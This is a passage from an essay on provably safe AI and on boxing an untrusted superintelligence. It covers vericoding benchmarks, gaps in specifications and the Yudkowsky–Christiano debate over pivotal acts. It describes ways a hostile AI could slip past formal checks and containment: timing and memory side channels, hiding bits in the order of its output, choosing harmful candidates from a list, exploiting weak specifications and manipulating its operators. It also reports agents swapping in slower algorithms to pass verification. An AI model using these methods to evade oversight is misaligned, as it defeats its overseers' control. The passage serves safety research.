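Writing software is the most ambitious candidate. The physicist Max Tegmark wants people to use powerful neural networks to write ordinary programs that come with proofs, instead of deploying the networks directly. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) divide the work into four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing a specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that the code does. They would keep humans in charge of the specification, with AI help.

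The specification for a program that finds the largest number in a list could require the result to be in the list and to be at least as large as every number in it. The AI writes the program and a proof that it meets both requirements for every possible list, and a checker examines the proof. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) calls this vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding", where people describe what they want in plain English and hope the result works.

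*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on thousands of specifications. Between them, the models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The best single model in each language solved about 68%, 31% and 18%. Most solutions needed fewer than 100 lines of code.

Dafny's high score has a drawback, because people have to trust the large automatic solver that finds much of each proof. Tegmark notes that a proof checker can be as short as 300 lines of Python, but that figure is for Metamath, a much simpler proof language.

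Later results depend heavily on how hard the programs are. In *AlgoVeri*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 77 textbook algorithms and argued that easy tasks had inflated earlier scores. Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 40% of the 77 in Dafny, 25% in Rust and 8% in Lean. AI agents now do far better on simpler Lean problems. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) report that agents solved up to 96% of the problems with sound specifications in a collection of 161. In the original evaluation, models had solved one of the 161.

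Agents have also begun to handle whole software projects. In *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), the best system wrote and fully proved 27 of 43 projects within 90 minutes each. A superintelligence would presumably finish them all, so safety depends more on what a successful proof guarantees than on how many projects an agent can complete.

### What a specification leaves out

A specification for sorting usually requires the output to be in order and to contain the same items as the input. Bubble sort and merge sort both satisfy it. Bubble sort repeatedly swaps neighbouring items, while merge sort sorts each half of the list and then combines them. For a million items, bubble sort needs about 500 billion comparisons and merge sort about 20 million. Existing systems already choose less efficient algorithms that still meet a specification. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent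 replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, slower one that met the same specifications.

A hostile AI could exploit the freedom by writing a sorting program that is fast on nearly every list but takes an hour whenever a particular customer's name appears. Anyone who noticed the delay would learn that the name was on the list, and anyone who could add the name could stall the system. The program could also use up the computer's memory on a chosen input, or leave private data in memory where another program might read it.

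Side effects are changes that a program makes besides returning its result, such as writing a file or sending a message. *Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment* gives an extreme example, a program that sorts a list and also starts a nuclear war. Some programming languages can prevent most side effects by allowing a function only to return a value. They cannot prevent a function from taking time or using memory, because every program does both.

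Even the returned value can hide information if the task has more than one correct answer. A list of distinct numbers has only one sorted order, so every correct program returns the same list. But if a program sorts customers by surname and 1,000 surnames each belong to two customers, it can choose the order within each pair and hide 1,000 bits in its output. The specification can prevent this by requiring customers with the same surname to stay in their original order.

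A compression program gives a real example of such a gap. A Lean theorem guarantees that decompressing a file the program compressed returns the original. An AI agent still found two faults, discussed in *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026). One let an attacker make the program unavailable, and no specification covered that case. The other was in the supporting C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on and that the proofs assume is correct. The theorem also doesn't require compression to make files smaller, so a program that just copied them would satisfy it.

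### Who writes the specification

If the AI writes both the program and its specification, it can choose what gets checked. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reran another team's method with Claude Opus 4.7 on a set of simple programming tasks. The Dafny verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no clause about what the output should be. For those programs, Dafny had confirmed little more than that they were well formed and would finish.

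The team's own method checks every program against a separate specification, which an AI also writes. Even so, 11% of the verified programs in one evaluation and 15% in another failed hidden tests of their behaviour. The paper gives the example of a specification for finding the largest number in a list that requires only that the result not be negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would meet that specification.

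In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran 13,716 AI-written programs and their specifications through a verifier for Rust. Only 42.3% of those it accepted raised no flags in three further checks on the specification, though some flags reflect a failed proof attempt rather than a confirmed fault. In one example, a program had to return a shortest list from a collection, but the specification fixed only the length of the result and did not require it to come from the collection. Given a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], a program could return [9] and still meet the specification.

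People make these mistakes too. Sosso and colleagues found arguably wrong human-written specifications in 80 of the 161 problems they examined, and the collection's creators accepted every finding. Another 13 plain-English descriptions had a second reasonable reading that the official specification excluded.

These faults seem to have been mostly accidental, but a hostile superintelligence would look for the gap that served it best. Halberstadt admitted he did not know how to turn a plain-language request into a formal specification. He suggested defining a score for how closely a specification matches an English text, then asking the AI for a specification that scores above some level. That would probably make things worse, since many specifications would pass and the AI could search among them for one that means something else.

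The AI can help find some mistakes in a specification. In Vero, an agent that suspects a specification is impossible to satisfy can submit a proof that it is, and a program can check the proof. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this process does not show whether a specification is correct or complete. A specification that demands too little is easy to satisfy, so an AI that benefits from the gap has no reason to mention it.

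Tegmark and Omohundro think some useful specifications are easy to write, such as one stating that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But a proof that a computer meets this specification would cover only the machine as its designers described it. An attacker could still persuade an employee to reveal a password, or use a physical effect like Rowhammer that the description leaves out.

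### Choosing from a list that people wrote

Suppose a laboratory has designed 1,000 vaccine candidates but can afford to test only a few. It asks the AI which is best. The receiver accepts only a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and the laboratory puts that candidate through the trials it had already planned. The AI has about ten bits of free choice and cannot alter any of the candidates.

No program can confirm that the AI's chosen candidate is the best, and the laboratory can test only whether it works. If the candidate fails, the laboratory has wasted one trial and learned not to trust the AI, but a working candidate may save it hundreds of experiments.

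Asking for a new vaccine would be far more dangerous than asking for a key. There are 20²⁰⁰ possible proteins 200 amino acids long, so an AI that could choose any of them would have about 864 bits of freedom in its answer. It could design a protein that protects people during the trial and harms them ten years later.

The list limits this danger but does not eliminate it. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 has a serious, slow effect that the trials would miss. A candidate picked at random from the list then has a 0.01% chance of being harmful. A hostile AI that can recognise the effect will pick a harmful candidate whenever the list contains one, which has a probability of about 9.5%. If the AI designs the vaccine itself, it can make the harm almost certain.

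The laboratory should therefore ask only about candidates it would be willing to test anyway, and it should test the chosen one as carefully as if it had been picked at random. It should also know where the list came from, because if researchers used AI tools to suggest candidates, an AI may have written some of the options.

If the AI chooses repeatedly, it can in effect design the result. Suppose the researchers make 1,000 variants of the vaccine it picked, ask it to pick again, and keep repeating this. After 87 rounds, the AI has made about as many bits of choice as it would need to specify a 200-amino-acid protein directly. It can still choose only among variants that people offer, but over many rounds it can lead them to a vaccine that nobody would have put on the original list. Plant breeders produce new varieties the same way, without designing any individual plant.

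Asking for extra detail also gives the AI more free choice. If it chooses among 1,000 recipes for steel, it has about 10 bits of free choice. If it also predicts the strength and density of the result as two three-digit numbers, it has about 30. The predictions are useful because the laboratory can test them, but it should not use them for anything else until it has tested them.

### Molecules, machines, theories and advice

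Designing a new drug does not meet the conditions, because nobody can fully check a proposed molecule. A program can confirm its chemical formula and perhaps estimate how well it fits a target protein, but nobody can calculate everything it will do in a human body. A clinical trial reveals only the effects that researchers measure, in the people who take part, before the trial ends.

Machine designs usually fail the uniqueness condition first. Engineers can specify a pump's flow, weight and power consumption, and a simulation can test a design against those numbers. Many designs would pass, and the AI could choose one with a part that fails after five years, or one that only a certain factory can make. Engineers also have to read what the AI wrote, because they need to study the drawings before they build anything.

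Scientific theories also fail the uniqueness condition first. A program can compare a formula's predictions with past measurements, but infinitely many formulas fit any finite set of measurements. Choosing the simplest formula leaves fewer candidates if people define "simplest" in advance. A theory is valuable mainly because people understand it and apply it to new problems, so they have to read it and cannot limit its use beforehand. For example, the chemists who discovered nuclear fission in 1938 could not have listed what others would do with it.

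There is no check for strategic advice. A government that follows the AI's plan in a crisis cannot rerun the crisis to see whether another plan would have worked better. The advice is also free text, written to change what its readers do.

Proposals for aligning AI can't be checked either because, as Aaronson pointed out, nobody can yet state mathematically what it means for an AI to do what people want. The AI also has an obvious interest in the outcome, and people would use its answer to build another powerful AI. If part of the problem can be stated precisely, such as whether a particular program can ever send data over a network, people can ask about that part separately. The answer may meet all four conditions even though the whole proposal would not.

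### Which conditions can stand in for others

Tasks in mathematics and programming usually fail the uniqueness condition first, but their answers can still be checked mechanically. Tasks that depend on how bodies, markets or governments behave also fail the mechanical check condition. People then ask the AI to explain itself because they cannot test the answer any other way, which means reading free text. The bounded use condition tends to fail last, when readers act on what they have understood. A stolen software-signing key is an exception because it meets the first three conditions and fails only on bounded use.

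When a task has several right answers, limiting how the answer is used can sometimes make up for this, as it does with RSA private exponents. A hospital that only wants to know whether a workable rota exists can have the checker turn on a lamp if the proposed rota works, then delete the rota. When an answer can't be checked, restricting the superintelligence to a short list of options can partly make up for this, as long as people would accept any of them.

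When more than one answer can pass the check, a more reliable checker doesn't make up for that unless it also rejects more answers. A second proof checker would still accept the sorting program that pauses for an hour, but a time limit in the specification would rule it out. Having only one true answer also gives no protection if we can't check it. The question "Will this drug harm anyone within 30 years?" has only one true answer, but the AI could send the false one and we couldn't tell when we received it.

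Nothing can replace a bounded use, because the other conditions limit what the AI can put into an answer but not what people do with it.

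## Whether answers this safe are useful enough

A use is bounded only if people already understand its effects, so anything safe enough to accept may be too weak to matter. Opening an old archive helps an organisation, but it doesn't make a hostile AI that somebody else builds next year any less dangerous. Yudkowsky calls an action large enough to end that danger a pivotal act. In a fictional dialogue between Alice and Bob, he argues that an AI restricted enough to be safe cannot help anyone perform one.

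### Alice's box

Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that its safety depends on her ability to give it that goal and no other. He adds that it would be less useful than an AI that acts in the world and could protect people from later AIs. He considers the restriction a bad trade if it makes the AI only 0.01% safer. An AI that answers by writing the code for a more powerful AI would be just as useful as one that acts in the world, but no easier to build safely.

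Alice then takes away the AI's freedoms one at a time.

| Alice's restriction | Bob's reply |
|---|---|
| Seal the AI in a chamber on the Moon, with one radio link for answers | The radio waves depend on currents in its circuits, which it might control |
| Run it inside three layers of simulation and tell it nothing about its hardware | It can manipulate the person who receives the answers |
| Tell it nothing about humans | It can deduce a great deal from its own code |
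| Allow only a few bits per answer | It can signal through timing |
| Fix the timing | What interesting thing could anyone do with a few bits? |
| Ask which of two policies would better protect the world from AI | It may cooperate with a future AI, so its answer could lead people towards building one |
| Accept only proofs of theorems that people chose beforehand, with a verifier that outputs 0 or 1 before thermite destroys it | This might actually work, but it is now useless |

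The last design is the Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle. It is named after the standard axioms of set theory, from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics. It works much like Halberstadt's theorem-proving oracle.

Alice protests that the box could settle the Riemann hypothesis and take mathematics further than humans could in 200 years. Bob asks how that would save the world. He speaks for researchers at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, who hardly ever had an exact theorem they still needed to prove or disprove. When they did, it took them about a week at most. With Alice's box, some branches of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's own field would have gained perhaps a month, because most of the work there is in thinking up the theorems.

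Alice finally suggests letting the AI propose theorems too, such as the outline of an AI that can safely build its own successors. Bob objects that the AI would then have many ways to influence how people design future AIs, and could hide a fatal flaw in the outline.

Bob's estimate of a month may be too low, because it assumes that researchers would keep working as they did without the box. If a verdict took a minute, they could write down 1,000 rival definitions of a safe successor and ask which have a property they care about, though people would still have to think of the right definition and property. The AI could influence this research only by withholding proofs.

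### Plans that people cannot check

In 2022, Yudkowsky gave a more general, four-step argument as the thirtieth point in a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone.

1. People cannot perform a pivotal act today, or they would not need the AI.
2. A plan for one must therefore use facts about the world that the AI has worked out and people have not.
3. Without those facts, people cannot work out everything the plan will do.
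4. If people can fully understand an AI's plans before it acts, the AI is much weaker than they are at that kind of task.

He concludes that no output is both pivotal and something people can check before they use it.

The recovered key shows that the third step does not always hold. The organisation could not have found p, yet it knows what will happen when it uses p, because it lacked only a number. Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger when the missing knowledge concerns how the world works. To escape the argument, people would need a pivotal plan that they could write out in full except for one part that a program can check.

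Nobody has publicly identified such a plan. Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal act is burning all the GPUs, the processors that companies use to train AI. He uses it to show roughly how much power an AI would need, and doesn't recommend doing it. Nanomachines sent to do this would have to find the processors in a complicated world, and no instructions that people could check in advance would cover everything the machines might encounter. He adds that a sponge is safe, but it won't stop another company from building a hostile AI six months later.

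An action can have enormous effects without being hard to understand. Vaccination had eradicated smallpox by 1980, and doctors knew what each dose would do. But they had learned this from nearly two centuries of use, whereas Yudkowsky expects people to get only one try with a dangerous AI.

### What people might ask for

Christiano was more hopeful in 2010. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* he strongly suspected that safe answers from a hostile AI would make it "astronomically easier" to build a friendly one, meaning an AI whose goals are good for people, though he was not sure they would be enough. His scheme for extracting the answers failed, but his view of their value applies equally to answers that people obtain safely another way.

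In an earlier post, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, he had described the most ambitious request, which was to ask the hostile AI to design a friendly one and have a program test the design before anyone ran it. A commenter thought it very unlikely that people would ever be able to verify a mind built by a hostile superintelligence but not to build a friendly AI themselves. The proofs this commenter had in mind show that an AI written by trusted programmers stays friendly as it modifies itself. They would not work on a finished AI from an enemy.

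One commenter replied that people need only a formal language in which to define friendliness, because the superintelligence can find the proof, but conceded that writing the definition might be as hard as the original problem. Another commenter suggested giving the AI only the parts of the problem whose answers can be checked securely. This is much closer to asking for a key, but it helps only if the parts people can separate out include the difficult ones.

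The 2022 post that proposed interactive proofs for an untrusted AI was partly a response to Yudkowsky's list. Its author rated four kinds of request.

| Request | Possible? | Pivotal? |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs, software and hardware to a specification, software vulnerabilities, broken ciphers | pretty clearly | probably not |
| Nanotechnology | unclear | clearly |
| More capable AI | probably | no |
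| AI that people can understand | unclear | maybe |

Codebreaking is in the first row. The author expected it to give its owners money and power, but warned that news of it would probably attract more investment in AI, which could bring the danger closer.

Because mathematical laws describe physics and chemistry, people might be able to use nanotechnology by specifying a machine that builds things from individual molecules and asking the superintelligence for a design. One commenter objected that a lamp showing that a design exists would leave people with the hard job of finding it. The author replied that they could get the design by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, with a proof for each answer.

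The AI would then have no choice of design, but any mistake in the specification would still matter. If engineers forgot to require that the machine stop copying itself, the first design to meet the specification might copy itself forever. The author admitted being unqualified to judge how hard the specification would be to write.

To get an AI that people can understand, researchers could define a set of programs simple enough to read, then ask the superintelligence for the one that makes the fewest errors on a fixed collection of examples, with ties broken alphabetically. Reading that program would be much safer than reading most of what a hostile superintelligence writes, because the superintelligence would have no choice over its contents. Like any trained system, the program might still behave badly on inputs unlike the examples, and the researchers would have to notice this when they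 read it. The superintelligence would also have to prove that no other program in the set does better, which may not be practical.

### What each answer costs

Bob says Alice's box would be useless even if MIRI had had it from the beginning at no cost, so Yudkowsky and his critics are not disagreeing about price.

Speed matters to anyone who hopes to use the box. At ten minutes a question, Christiano's slow extraction method would take 38 years to produce a million-bit design. His faster method would take less than seven hours, though neither method is secure.

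The box can also make the AI much slower. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* proposes running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a program without being able to read the program or its output. *FHE Can't Save Us*, a critique from 2024, estimates that this multiplies the computation by between 1,000 and 1,000,000. An hour's work would take six weeks at the lower figure and 114 years at the higher one. The organisation with the lost key avoids this slowdown by relying on physical isolation.

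### One decisive act or many smaller gains

Christiano's 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's list was *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, where he calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He argues that AI can greatly reduce the danger without any single decisive step. It can advance alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and use up the opportunities that a hostile AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively.

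Christiano was writing about AIs that share human aims, so the argument does not automatically extend to an untrusted one. But an untrusted superintelligence could do some of the same work under strict conditions. Factoring RSA-2048 would be convincing evidence of its abilities, but not of its goals. It could also report inputs that make widely used programs fail. A checker can confirm each failure, and people can write the repairs themselves, which leaves fewer weaknesses for the next hostile AI to exploit. Each repair would help even if the untrusted AI withheld the worst weaknesses.

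Codebreaking looks more useful from this point of view. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026), argues that AI has become good at breaking ciphers at an ideal time, because the world is now replacing its public-key encryption. Finding weaknesses now can keep a bad scheme from becoming a standard, as happened with HAWK.

Bob would call this adding one more thing to a big pool. Whether the pool fills quickly enough depends on how much time there is. Yudkowsky expects that five more groups will be able to destroy the world within two years of the first, and repaired software would not stop them all. Christiano expects AI to speed up alignment research considerably before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. If he is right, people would get much of the help they need from weaker systems and would need less from an untrusted superintelligence.

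Seeking one decisive act also conflicts with the requirement of bounded use. Christiano points out that a laboratory with enough power to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, and that governments would treat it as a threat to their existence. Even if the AI's design for the necessary machines were safe, nobody could predict how those governments would respond.

### Whether people can write down what they want

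Christiano also rejects Yudkowsky's claim that people could not check a pivotal plan. He says checking a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every field of research and development. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* says this belief is probably the root of its author's disagreements with him.

Experience in research supports Christiano when whoever proposed the solution was trying to get it right. It is weaker evidence about a hostile superintelligence, which can search for a bad solution that will pass the check. Checking can also be harder than doing the work yourself. A programmer can stick to methods they know well, but someone checking a stranger's program has to understand whatever methods the stranger used.

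Often there is no definite standard to check an answer against. One participant in a later discussion of this disagreement gave the example of choosing a refrigerator. If a buyer could write a formula that scored every refrigerator, a simple program could pick the best one. The choice is difficult because nobody has that formula, and more computing power would not provide it.

In 2023, David Dalrymple (known as davidad) proposed a way around Yudkowsky's thirtieth point. People would check a mathematical description of the relevant part of the world and a specification of what must not happen there, and a program, instead of people, would check that the AI's plan meets the specification. He argued that scientific principles and requirements are far simpler than engineering blueprints. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), of which he was the lead author, sets out the same three components: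 a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

For the lost key, the world model is arithmetic, which nobody disputes. Dalrymple wanted specifications for larger matters, such as supplying clean water or avoiding a catastrophe. A critic asked how a specification could rule out AI propaganda that leaves everyone effectively insane, since that seems to require a theory of good reasoning. Dalrymple answered that the AI would output only a small control program and a proof about its effects, and that the specification would penalise plans that push events away from their normal course. The critic replied that any useful plan changes the future in countless ways, and that it was unclear how to permit those changes but forbid propaganda. Dalrymple put the chance that his approach would work in time at only about 30%.

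The British research agency ARIA has funded this approach since 2024. The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its safety. Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that timely international agreement had become less likely, and that the programme would focus on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. She also expects that as machines take over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. The programme's other intended uses, such as balancing electricity grids and designing clinical trials, could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, but none would end the danger from hostile AI.

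### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

When Yudkowsky wrote the dialogue, a machine that could settle hard theorems on request was imaginary. The idea is much less imaginary now that OpenAI has published 722 manuscripts by a single model. UC Santa Barbara's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* describes a smaller case from the summer of 2026, in which two teams learned on the same afternoon that each had an AI-assisted proof of the same open problem. Neither paper has been peer reviewed, but two specialists have said the results appear convincing. One of them, Broadbent, worries about graduate students because she would normally give them this kind of problem.

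These results support Alice's claim that a box could greatly advance mathematics. They don't refute Bob, because in both cases the AI worked on problems that people had already stated, and Bob considers stating the problem most of the work in his own field.

An AI may well become good at stating problems too. That would help people who trust it, but if the AI were hostile, Bob's last objection would apply again, because the AI would be choosing what people try to prove. To show that Bob is wrong about a box that only gives verdicts, alignment researchers would have to write down a theorem whose proof would make them willing to run an AI they now refuse to run. Aaronson doubts that anyone can yet state mathematically what it means for an AI to be nice, which suggests that researchers are not close to writing such a theorem.
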